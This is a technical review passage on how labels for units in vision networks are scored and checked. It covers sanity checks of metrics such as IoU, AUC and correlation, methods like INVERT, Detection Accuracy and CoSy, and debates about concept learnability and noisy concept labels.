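| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, inputs with the concept against those without | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| AUC, active inputs against inactive ones | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
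| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |

Only the last five passed. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs on the concept vector.

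The table's AUC rows need careful reading because AUC has two versions. The version defined earlier, which compares inputs with and without the concept, cannot detect labels that are too narrow. The other version, which compares the concept's values on active and inactive inputs, is poor at detecting labels that are too broad.

IoU had one weak result that its average does not show. For the output units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, IoU fell for only 57% of the units after the deletion, while correlation fell for 99%. The results for hidden units may also overstate how well IoU works, because the right concept for a hidden unit is unknown and the group used the concept with the highest IoU at an active share of 0.5%. In the two settings with hidden units, IoU fell for at least 99.8% of the units in both tests.

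IoU can also fail the extra labels test when the match is poor and the unit is active on many inputs. From the group's formulas, random extra labels raise the IoU if

$$\frac{u}{w} > \text{IoU}$$

where $w$ is the number of inputs on which the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Suppose a unit is active on 5% of the pixels, a concept covers 1%, and their IoU is 0.03. Doubling the concept's area at random raises the IoU to 0.033. With Network Dissection's active share of 0.5%, $u/w$ is at most about 0.005, so this can't happen to a unit that passes the 0.04 cut-off.

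Randomly deleting or adding labels is a crude model of real categories, so the group repeated the tests with WordNet. They replaced a concept with its largest subclass for the missing labels test and with its smallest superclass for the extra labels test. The same five scores passed, although the percentages changed for some scores. For instance, the second version of AUC fell for 52% of units with a real superclass, compared with 17% with random extra labels. Changing the share of labels deleted or added also made little difference to which scores passed.

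### Rare concepts

Precision and recall fail by definition. Precision doesn't count the unit's active inputs outside the concept, so deleting concept labels at random leaves it the same on average. Recall doesn't count inputs on which the unit is inactive, so adding labels there doesn't change it. AUC, MAD and accuracy fail because most concepts are rare.

Suppose 10 images in a set of 10,000 show a violin, and a unit is active on exactly those 10. Its AUC and IoU for "violin" are both 1. Deleting five of the labels leaves 5 images labelled "violin" and 9,995 without the label, 5 of which also activate the unit. The labelled images tie with those 5 and rank above the other 9,990, so the AUC falls only to 0.99975, even though half the violin images are now mislabelled. The IoU falls to 0.5, because its calculation leaves out the 9,990 images with no violin.

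In general, if the concept is present in a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, deleting half of an ideal unit's labels lowers the AUC by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(2-\gamma)}$$

which shrinks towards zero as the concept becomes rarer. The table gives the group's simulated falls for ideal units after half the labels are deleted.

| Share of inputs with the concept | IoU | Correlation (rescaled to 0–1) | AUC | MAD |
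|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

When a concept is as rare as an ImageNet class (0.1% of images) or the average Broden scene (38 of 63,305 images, or 0.06%), AUC and MAD hardly distinguish the right label from one that covers only half of its images. But AUC mostly passed the tests on bird attributes, each of which is present in at least 5% of the images.

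The 0.001 threshold makes the result look more clear-cut than it is. For an ideal unit with perfect labels, a fall of 0.0003 would still leave the right label on top. But with real data, a few wrong labels or an unusual selection of images could easily outweigh that difference. For recall, the difference in the extra labels test is exactly zero.

Gale and colleagues' signal-detection measures have the same weakness. They choose the threshold by informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Informedness equals twice the score NeuronEval calls "inverse balanced accuracy", minus one. That score fell for only 64% of real units in the missing labels test. Removing half the labels at random doesn't change the hit rate on average, and it hardly changes the false-alarm rate for a rare class. The measures can detect that a unit responds to too many things, but not that a label covers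 only part of what the unit responds to.

Sampling can also spoil a good score. Bills and colleagues computed correlation on a sample that combined the inputs with the highest activations and some random ones, because having a language model judge every input is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a sample drawn half from the top 0.2% of inputs by activation and half at random. In the extra labels test, correlation fell for only 60% of units on this sample, compared with 99.9% on the full data. A sample with so many highly active inputs makes correlation behave like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for explanations that had very high scores in Bills and colleagues' work.

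### Units whose concept is known

For some units, the right concept is known. Each output unit of an ImageNet classifier stands for one class, and training has made it respond to that class. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units to test the scores directly:

1. They scored every combination of a unit and a concept.
2. They marked the one right concept for each unit and treated all others as wrong.
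3. They measured how well the score separated right pairs from wrong ones, using AUPRC. A result of 1 means that every right pair scored higher than every wrong one, and random guessing gives about 0.

They did this in ten settings, each time using 5% of the units to choose details such as the activation threshold and the other 95% for the test. The table gives the average over the ten settings and the results for two of them, both with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The first uses only the model's 1,000 class units, and the second adds 400 units for broader categories.

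| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC, inputs with the concept against those without | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

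Recall is almost perfect when the vocabulary is 1,000 classes that don't overlap, because no label is too broad. It falls to 0.08 when the vocabulary also includes broader categories. The second result is more relevant to vocabularies such as Broden's, whose concepts overlap.

Correlation clearly outscores IoU. The group thinks this is because binary scores lose information when they reduce activations to active or inactive, and it is hard to find one threshold that suits all units. IoU's lead over the scores that failed the sanity checks is much smaller. Inverse balanced accuracy, which failed, also averages 0.81.

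The test compares pairs from different units with each other, so a score does well only if a value such as 0.3 means roughly the same for every unit. Counting detectors with a single cut-off for a whole layer relies on the same assumption. A score could find the best label for each unit and still be unsuitable for deciding which units pass the cut-off.

Cosine similarity came second, but adding a constant to every activation can change its results. This should not affect what the units detect, since the next layer could cancel it out. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network trained on bird attributes, the result for cosine similarity dropped from 0.90 to 0.04 in their table, while the results for all the other scores stayed the same. They recommend correlation instead.

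Both tests have limits, and the group describes several of them:

- Output units may differ systematically from hidden units, so the ranking in the second test may not carry over to the units that Network Dissection labels. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which proposes a method for labelling units, also notes that matching output units to class names says nothing about the accuracy of labels in the layer before.
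- Passing the sanity checks is necessary but not sufficient. A score that fails is unreliable on its own, but a score that passes can still be bad in other ways.
- The framework covers explanations of which inputs activate a unit. It does not cover the unit's effect on the network's output, which was also Freiesleben's objection to relying on IoU.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the two tests a good starting point but says a rigorous theoretical analysis is still missing. Its own theory is mainly about how scores converge as the number of images grows.

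The passing scores also require more human ratings. Recall requires ratings only for the inputs on which the unit is active, while correlation and IoU require them for all inputs, most of which don't contain the concept. As of 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that used any of the five passing scores.

### INVERT: AUC with a significance test

Several proposed replacements for IoU came before the sanity checks. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only a list of the concepts in each image, not their outlines. INVERT averages a unit's activation map to get one value per image, computes the AUC for every concept, and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest AUC. It can also search for formulas such as "dog or llama".

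A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group of values tends to be higher than another, then gives the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance. Bykov and colleagues added the test because Network Dissection often reports small IoU scores, which might be accidental. For one unit in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

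The test is easy to pass. For a class with 50 images in a set of 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is already significant at the usual level of 0.05, though a unit with that AUC is barely better than chance at recognising the class. The 0.05 level also assumes that the label was fixed in advance. Bykov and colleagues' ImageNet vocabulary has 1,473 entries, and for a unit unrelated to any of them, about 70 would pass the test by chance. The p-value for the best label therefore needs to be corrected for the number of labels tried.

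To see how often the labels were right, they applied INVERT and Network Dissection to output units whose class is known.

| Network | Task | Network Dissection | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | outlining objects | 95.1% | 98.8% |
| FCN | outlining objects | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ResNet18 | classifying ImageNet photographs | 19.2% | 73.2% |
| GoogLeNet | classifying ImageNet photographs | 19.7% | 82.2% |
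| DenseNet161 | classifying ImageNet photographs | 19.1% | 86.9% |

The gap for the classifiers is partly due to the set-up. ImageNet has boxes, not outlines, so the group made masks from the boxes. An output unit has only one value per photograph, so it has no map to compare with a box. At the standard active share of 0.5%, each unit is active on 100 of the 20,000 test photographs, but an average class has only 20. Even an ideal unit for such a class must therefore be active on about 80 photographs from other classes, and a similar class with larger boxes could easily have a higher IoU. The two methods are almost equal for the networks that outline objects, which suit Network Dissection.

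INVERT's AUC is the version that fell for only 52.8% of units in the missing labels test, so one would expect its labels to be too narrow. Bykov and colleagues noticed this in 2023. They found that the labels with the highest AUC usually consist of a single class with few images, and they therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For unit 88 in a ResNet18, the label changes as this minimum rises:

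| Label | AUC | Share of images covered |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.96 | 0.3% |
| recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.92 | 0.7% |
| public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 0.82 | 1.6% |

The minimum reduces the bias but adds another choice that determines the label. The group presents this choice as a trade-off between simple, broad labels and precise ones, and the user can't tell where to stop from AUC alone.

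### Detection Accuracy

IoU has a separate problem when a label can be a formula that combines several concepts, because a search through formulas almost always finds one with a higher IoU than the best single concept. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) give the example of a unit whose IoU rises from 0.049 to 0.169 as its formula grows to ten terms, listing bullrings, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds. They argue against judging a label by the same score that the search maximised.

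Their alternative, Detection Accuracy, is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's mask overlaps the concept's outline at all. A unit whose mask overlaps the lamp in 60 of the 100 photographs that have a lamp scores 0.6 for "lamp", no matter how much of each lamp it covers.

Makinwa and colleagues compared single concepts from Network Dissection with formulas of three concepts, for four networks trained on Places365. The formula had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of the units in every network. The single concept had the higher Detection Accuracy for 56% of the units in ResNet18, 54% in ResNet50, 56% in DenseNet161 and 38% in AlexNet.

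Makinwa and colleagues also checked how the two scores relate to the network's performance. For each unit in ResNet18, they measured how often the network correctly classified the images on which the unit was active and its label was present. Across units, this rate had a correlation of 0.58 with the Detection Accuracy of the single concepts and 0.04 with their IoU. They infer that Detection Accuracy better reflects how the concepts contribute to correct predictions. The higher correlation could also arise because large, prominent objects are easier both for a mask to touch and for the network to use.

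In NeuronEval's terms, Detection Accuracy is precision measured on whole images, with the added condition that the unit is active in the right place. The sanity checks on precision should therefore apply to it, although Oikarinen and colleagues did not test it under this name. If we remove the concept's label from a random half of its images, the unit is still active on the concept in about the same share of the images that keep the label, so Detection Accuracy would fail the missing labels test. It would pass the extra labels test.

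Detection Accuracy's preference for short labels is questionable because the score may not reward a broader label even when that label is the right one. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the Detection Accuracy of "horse or dog" is the average of the scores for "horse" and "dog", weighted by how common each is, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. For a unit that responds equally to all animals, a label that covers only horses can therefore score just as well as a broader one. When Makinwa and colleagues used Detection Accuracy to select labels during the search, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet18 ended up with a single concept, and both scores were less closely related to the network's accuracy. They advise against selecting labels this way and suggest using Detection Accuracy only to decide when a search should stop adding terms.

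La Rosa and Gilpin still used Detection Accuracy in 2025, but they paired it with Activation Coverage, a form of recall that measures the share of the unit's activations that lie within the labelled regions. Reading the two scores together can reveal labels that are too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends evaluating a label on different images from those that produced it. This would also help to show whether a long formula has a higher IoU only because the search had more combinations to try.

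### CoSy: generated images

Some methods write free descriptions, for which no annotated images exist. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues developed *CoSy* to check such descriptions with an image generator. The procedure has three steps:

1. The generator produces a set of images from the label, for example 50 pictures of a submarine.
2. The network processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually from the data used to validate the network, and the unit's average activation on each image is recorded.
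3. Two scores compare the activations on the generated images with those on the control set. One is AUC, and the other is MAD divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues first checked that the procedure scores a right label above a random one. For output units of four ImageNet classifiers, the right class had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen class had 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested three labelling methods on 50 hidden units in each of six networks. Average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text, and from 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours INVERT, which chooses its labels by maximising AUC. MILAN's descriptions, such as "white areas", are also hard for an image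 generator to draw, so a low score may be due to the generator rather than the label.

Rejecting a random label is an easy test for a score, because the label is usually completely wrong. A label that is slightly too narrow is harder to detect. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and a tenth of the control photographs show dogs. Generated images of poodles all activate the unit, so "poodle" gets an AUC of 0.95, the same as "dog". If a fifth of the generated animals are dogs, "animal" gets only 0.55.

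This matches the sanity checks, in which both AUC and MAD detected labels that were too broad but often missed labels that were too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues explain why methods with generated images tend to use these scores anyway. The procedure counts every control photograph as a negative, even though some contain the concept, so the concept vector already has missing labels. AUC and MAD barely react to missing labels, which is convenient here, whereas a score such as IoU would give the correct label "dog" a lower score because of the unlabelled dogs in the control set.

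Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining a score that catches overly broad labels with one that catches overly narrow labels. In 2023, Huang and colleagues did this by combining precision on generated text and recall on existing text into an F1 score. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC, which passed both sanity checks for ideal units. In the test with 400 broader categories, it scored 0.90, while the two versions alone scored 0.81 and 0.71.

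Later labelling methods still use CoSy's scores. *LINE* (2026) evaluates its labels with AUC and MAD, as CoSy does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses the AUC and the average activation on generated images, and points out that the average alone doesn't show whether a unit responds specifically to the label. It adds the correlation between the unit's activations on real photographs and another model's estimates of how strongly each photograph shows the label. Because every photograph has an estimate, a dog in the control set goes unlabelled only if the other model misses it. Oikarinen and colleagues had already proposed using such estimates to solve this problem.

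## Can a concept that is hard to learn explain a unit?

A matching score measures how closely a label fits a unit's activity, not whether the network learned to recognise the thing the label names. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this puts many explanations in doubt. Explaining a "bedroom" prediction by a bed assumes that the network learned to recognise beds and used them, along with other things, to recognise bedrooms. If beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms, the network probably recognises bedrooms in some other way, and "bed" appears in the explanation only because beds and bedrooms occur together.

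They therefore treat a concept's learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. They advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain, and no more than about 32 of them, because people lose track of longer lists.

The argument is about explanations of classes, but it also applies to unit labels. Calling a unit in a scene network a toilet detector suggests that the network can pick out toilets, and perhaps that it uses them to recognise bathrooms.

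### Measuring how hard a concept is

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the assumption on Broden's concepts and on 112 bird attributes from CUB, such as the colour of the wings:

1. They ran the probe images (from ADE20k in the case of Broden) through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and recorded the 512 values of the layer just before the classifier.
2. For every concept with more than 10 images, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell images with the concept from images without it.
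3. They compared the classifiers' scores with those that trained networks reached on the classes themselves, which are the 365 scenes of Places365 and the 200 species of CUB.

The score is normalised average precision. Ordinary average precision rates a classifier by how it ranks the images. One goes down the list from the highest-scoring image and notes, at each image that shows the concept, what share of the images so far show it. The average of these shares is the average precision. Each share is the classifier's precision at that point, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* would call recall if the classifier were a unit. At a cut-off $t$ on the classifier's score, it equals

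$$P(t) = \frac{H(t)\,N_c}{H(t)\,N_c + F(t)}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of images that show the concept, $H(t)$ is the share of those images above the cut-off (the hit rate), and $F(t)$ is the number of other images above it.

This measure depends heavily on how common the concept is. Suppose that, among 20,000 images, two classifiers each find 80% of their concept's images and raise a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one concept appears in 2,000 images, its classifier has 1,600 hits and 180 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. If the other appears in 20 images, its classifier has 16 hits and about 200 false alarms, so its precision is 7%. The rare concept looks far harder to learn, even though the two classifiers are equally good at separating images.

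Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, solved this by replacing $N_c$ with the same constant $N$ for every concept:

$$P_N(t) = \frac{H(t)\,N}{H(t)\,N + F(t)}$$

One detector had nearly the same average precision for people (0.200) and sheep (0.208), but the test set contained 4,528 people and only 242 sheep. After normalisation for this difference, the scores were 0.073 for people and 0.294 for sheep, so the detector was much better at telling sheep from everything else.

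Ramaswamy and colleagues set the constant so that every concept has the same base rate as a class, 1/365 for Broden and 1/200 for CUB. In the example with 20,000 images, $N$ is then about 55, and the two precisions become 20% and 18%. Random guessing would score roughly 0.3% on Broden and 0.5% on CUB.

### Concepts against classes

The median normalised average precision was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. For birds, the medians were further apart, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

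A score of 7.6% is better than it sounds, because a classifier that finds half of a concept's images and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others has a normalised precision of only about 6% at the Broden rate. The same group could still report an average AUC of around 90% for its 32 common concepts because a false-alarm rate of 2% barely lowers AUC. The comparison with the classes is still informative, because the classes are scored by the same standard and do much better.

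Medians might not show whether each class has a few easy concepts that explain it. To check, the group used Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), which writes a network's evidence for a class as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder. For each of ten random scene classes, they took the five concepts with the largest weights. The table shows six of the ten classes, with normalised average precision in per cent.

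| Scene class | Score | The five concepts and their scores | Easier than the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| bathroom | 43.3 | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 | 0 |
| kitchen | 33.9 | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 | 0 |
| art gallery | 27.4 | binder 42.6, drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 | 1 |
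| indoor store | 20.4 | shanties 72.5, patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 | 1 |
| lock chamber | 36.5 | water wheel 47.4, dam 43.7, boat 16.1, embankment 4.8, footbridge 4.1 | 2 |
| water park | 38.3 | roller coaster 73.0, hot tub 59.1, playground 44.9, ride 38.0, swimming pool 36.7 | 3 |

All ten scenes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene, and only 14 of the 50 concepts were easier. The bathroom is one of two scenes with no easier concept. Toilets come close, scoring 39.9 against 43.3 for the bathroom, and without error bars it is hard to know whether that gap is real. The other four concepts score less than half as high as the bathroom.

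The art gallery shows a difficulty with the group's advice. A rule that admits only concepts easier than the class would keep "binder", the only one that qualifies, and discard "painting" and "sculpture". For the indoor store, it would keep "shanties" and discard "shelf". This doesn't contradict the claim that learnability is necessary but not sufficient. But because the rule discards the concepts a person would choose, it can make an explanation worse, unless the network really hasn't learned to recognize paintings.

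### Can a class be easier than its parts?

A network that recognises bathrooms by their toilets and showers can be better at recognising bathrooms than toilets or showers, because it combines evidence from several concepts. The argument assumes this is impossible. Suppose a network decides by majority vote among five concepts and judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the vote is right 94% of the time. The class is then easier to recognise than any of the concepts, even though the decision depends only on them.

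Concept bottleneck models provide a real example. These networks first predict a list of concepts and then compute the class from those predictions. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such networks on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs with labelled attributes. The networks got 78.5% of the yes-or-no concepts right, yet they named the right animal 86.5% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from the concept predictions being graded values, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers. Even so, a class can be easier to predict than the average concept used to compute it.

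The bird result has a related problem, because its two scores come from different networks. The 65.9% for species comes from a concept bottleneck model trained on CUB, which computed the species from its own concept predictions. The 2.3% for concepts comes from separate classifiers on the features of a ResNet18 that had never been trained on CUB. Park and colleagues report that their bottleneck networks got 96.5% of CUB's concept labels right. Accuracy can overstate what a network has learned when most concepts are absent from most images, but 96.5% is hard to reconcile with the idea that these networks barely learned the concepts.

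A single unit is a linear classifier that gives one feature a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, so if the best possible linear classifier on a layer can't recognise toilets, no unit in that layer can either. But a trained classifier may not be the best possible one. With 512 weights and only a handful of toilet photographs to learn from, it may do worse than the best single unit.

### Reasons outside the network

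Some concepts may look hard because their classifiers had few examples to learn from. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives Places365 one to two million training images, so a network trained on it sees roughly 2,700 to 5,500 photographs of each scene. The concept classifiers had ADE20k's 19,733 photographs, and a concept needed only 11 positive ones to enter the test. If the group used the same split as in its other experiments (60% for training, 20% for tuning, 20% for testing), a concept with 11 positive images had about seven for training and two for testing. With two positive test images, the score depends largely on chance, which may explain the 42.6 for "binder".

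A shortage of training examples can't explain the bird result. CUB has about 5,900 training photographs, or 30 per species. Each of the 112 concepts is typical of at least ten species, so most concepts should have 300 photographs or more, which is more than each species has.

The annotation can also make a concept look hard, and normalisation amplifies the effect. Suppose a classifier is perfect, but the annotators failed to label some images that show the concept, or used another word for it. The classifier ranks those images as highly as the rest, and each one counts as a false alarm. If there are $U$ of them, the normalised average precision of this perfect classifier is about

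$$\frac{N}{N+U}$$

The table assumes 20,000 images, a base rate of 1/365, and annotators who miss a fifth of the images that show the concept.

| Share of images that show the concept | Images without the label | Average precision | Normalised average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | about 80% | 93% |
| 1% | 40 | about 80% | 58% |
| 10% | 400 | about 80% | 12% |

So a perfect classifier for a common concept can score only 12%. A scene class has little of this problem, because it appears in about 0.3% of the images. The problem is probably worst for vague concepts such as "field", which scores 6.8, and "slope", which scores 4.1, because one annotator might write "field" where another writes "grass" or "earth".

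Object size matters too, because the layer before a ResNet's classifier averages each unit's activation map into one number, and a small object contributes little to that average. The highest scores in the ten scenes are mainly for things that fill a photograph, such as tennis courts (74.0) and roller coasters (73.0), while many of the lowest are for small things such as cups (1.3) and sculptures (0.7). Network Dissection uses the map before averaging, so a unit could outline cups well even if the network's averaged features detect them poorly.

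A unit may also respond to only part of a concept. For example, a unit that responds to the rounded white rim of a toilet bowl would not respond to toilets seen from behind but would respond to some washbasins. "Toilet" would be a rough but useful label for it, even if toilets are hard to recognise in general.

Ramaswamy and colleagues answer some of these objections. Normalisation removes the direct effect of base rates, and the IBD check shows that the easy concepts are not simply the ones that explanations use. They also repeated the Broden test with features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so the result doesn't come from using a network trained on objects to recognise the contents of scenes. They don't report a test in which concepts and classes have equal numbers of training images, or one that separates poor annotation from poor recognition.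 The Places365 check doesn't cover the birds.

In their discussion, they suggest more cautiously that explanation methods sometimes find correlations and not causes, because the methods do pick out hard concepts when those concepts are available to them.

### What noisy labels do to concepts

Later work on concept bottleneck models shows how much the labels alone can change a concept's apparent difficulty. Park and colleagues randomly flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability and left the images unchanged.

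| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

The accuracy loss on CUB was very uneven. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than the average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for the susceptible concepts, worse than a coin toss, and 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all susceptible, so the damage fell on the concepts that an explanation would name. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" lost most of its weight in the prediction, while unrelated concepts gained weight.

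Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous in meaning. They also point to rarity, which a simple calculation supports. If a concept appears in 10% of the images and 40% of the labels flip, 42% of the images end up with the label, and only one in seven of those shows the concept. If the concept appears in half of the images, three in five of the labelled images show it. The same error rate therefore makes a positive label much less reliable for a rare concept.

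Real annotators don't err at random, and few datasets can have 40% of their labels wrong, so the figures exaggerate the problem for Broden. The training method also changes the outcome. Park and colleagues raised the accuracy of the susceptible concepts by about four percentage points with an optimiser that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) also flips labels at random, at rates from 10% to 40%, and reports that concept AUC drops significantly on most datasets with the usual training loss but holds up well with a different one. So two researchers with the same network and images could disagree about which concepts are hard if they used different training methods.

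### Do hard concepts win unit labels?

Hard concepts should be rare among a layer's detectors, since no unit can match them well. A small check is possible because twelve of the concepts from the ten scenes also appear among the ADE20k labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues published for 123 units of their Places365 network.

| Concept | Learnability score | Units with this label | Highest IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
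| grandstand | 44.4 | 1 | 0.097 |
| toilet | 39.9 | 2 | 0.049 |
| swimming pool | 36.7 | 1 | 0.044 |
| computer | 25.4 | 3 | 0.079 |
| work surface | 24.8 | 1 | 0.045 |
| stove | 18.2 | 1 | 0.064 |
| boat | 16.1 | 1 | 0.043 |
| bookcase | 13.5 | 2 | 0.109 |
| bathtub | 11.1 | 2 | 0.088 |
| painting | 10.5 | 1 | 0.119 |
| field | 6.8 | 4 | 0.060 |
| shelf | 4.2 | 2 | 0.074 |

Concepts that are hard to learn label units quite often. "Field", with a score of 6.8, labels four units, and "painting", with a score of 10.5, has the highest IoU. Only 3 of the 21 units have a label that is easier to learn than the median Places365 class. Easier concepts such as tennis courts, roller coasters, shanties, ruins and hot tubs all score above 59, but none of them labels a unit, probably because they are too rare in ADE20k to reach a high IoU. The sample is small and includes only units that passed the cut-off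 on both ADE20k and Pascal.

Some of the hard concepts may be hard only by the normalised measure, which is much more sensitive to missed annotations than IoU is. If annotators missed a fifth of a concept's area, a unit active on exactly the right pixels would still have an IoU of 0.8, but a perfect classifier for the concept could score 12% on the normalised measure. A unit's label can therefore be sound even though its concept fails the learnability test.

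Other hard concepts may become a unit's label because they often appear in the scenes the unit responds to. Unit 293 gets the label "shelf" on ADE20k (IoU 0.074) and "bottle" on Pascal (0.105). Perhaps it responds to rows of bottles, which tend to stand on shelves. Unit 278 gets "field" on ADE20k and "sheep" on Pascal. A unit can pass the IoU cut-off for a rare concept with about 95% of its activity elsewhere, so a unit that responds to cluttered kitchen counters could count as a stove detector.

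Labels for easier-to-learn concepts weren't more stable in this sample. The four units labelled with the easier concepts "grandstand", "toilet" or "swimming pool" all got a very different label on Pascal, while 8 of the other 17 units got the same or a similar one. Pascal may lack labels for some of these concepts, so learnability didn't necessarily cause the changes.

### Filtering the vocabulary and counting again

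The obvious experiment is to remove the hard concepts from Broden and recount a network's detectors, but no published study appears to have done it. Broden's minimum of 10 images per concept excludes rare concepts, whether or not they are hard to learn. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024) filters the vocabulary for unit labels by meaning rather than difficulty. It uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between words, to group near-synonyms such as "armchair" and "chair", and keeps one word from each group.

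Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a recount with their label-free method. They ask a language model for concepts that might help recognise each class, then train a new layer with one unit per concept on top of an existing network. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates how strongly each image shows each concept, and they train each unit to match the estimates for its concept. After training, they drop every concept whose unit has a similarity to those estimates below 0.45.

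This filter removed few concepts, reducing the total from 4,462 to 4,380 for ImageNet and from 147 to 142 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Classification accuracy barely changed in either case. One of the five concepts dropped for CIFAR-10 was "a wheel", although "four wheels" stayed and became one of the most important concepts for "automobile". An earlier filter for concepts missing from the photographs had removed "legs" and "long legs", even though the classes include horses and deer. The group chose the 0.45 cut-off by hand. These are also counts of units trained to match a concept, so they don't show how the filter would affect the units a network already has.

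Another learnability filter, which used a different measure, was even milder. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) trained linear classifiers on features from the layer before the classifier of an ImageNet ResNet18, the same kind of features that Ramaswamy and colleagues used. They used 100 images with each concept and 100 without it, and kept the concepts whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on held-out images. Of their 170 concepts, many of them adapted from Broden, 168 passed.

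The same classifier can pass one test and fail the other. One that detects half of a concept's images and wrongly flags 2% of other images is 74% accurate on equal numbers of each, so Abid and colleagues would keep the concept. Its normalised precision would be about 6%, far below that of the median Places365 class. Abid and colleagues were also limited to concepts with enough example images, which favours easier ones. Still, the choice of measure largely determines whether a filter removes 1% of a vocabulary or most of it.

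A recount that excludes hard-to-learn concepts would have to choose what to compare a concept's difficulty with, since a unit, unlike an IBD explanation, has no single class to serve as the reference. If the images and the scoring stay the same, removing concepts can only lower a unit's best IoU or leave it unchanged, so the number of detectors can fall but not rise. The number of unique detectors can rise or fall. For example, if two units share the label "field" and the filter removes it, their next-best labels might be "grass" and "earth", which would add one unique detector without any change in the network.

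### Testing the label on the unit

Even a concept that is easy to learn may not matter to the network. Freiesleben notes that removing labelled units reduced performance on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that ResNet would still recognise airplanes almost as well without its 37 airplane units. However, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), which describes units with formulas, found that the higher a unit's IoU, the more accurate an image network was when the unit was active ($r = 0.31$). This relation grew stronger with longer formulas. In a language model the relation was reversed, because units with simple descriptions tended to rely on superficial cues. The study concludes that the relation depends on the concepts one searches for.

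One can also check the label directly on the unit, regardless of how hard the concept is to learn. The method in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* proposes a concept for a unit and tests whether the concept strongly activates it. Its proposed concepts did so about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method. If pictures of toilets reliably activate a unit, it no longer matters much that toilets are hard for a classifier to learn. But this check is a form of precision, so it would also accept "toilet" for a unit that responds to all white porcelain.

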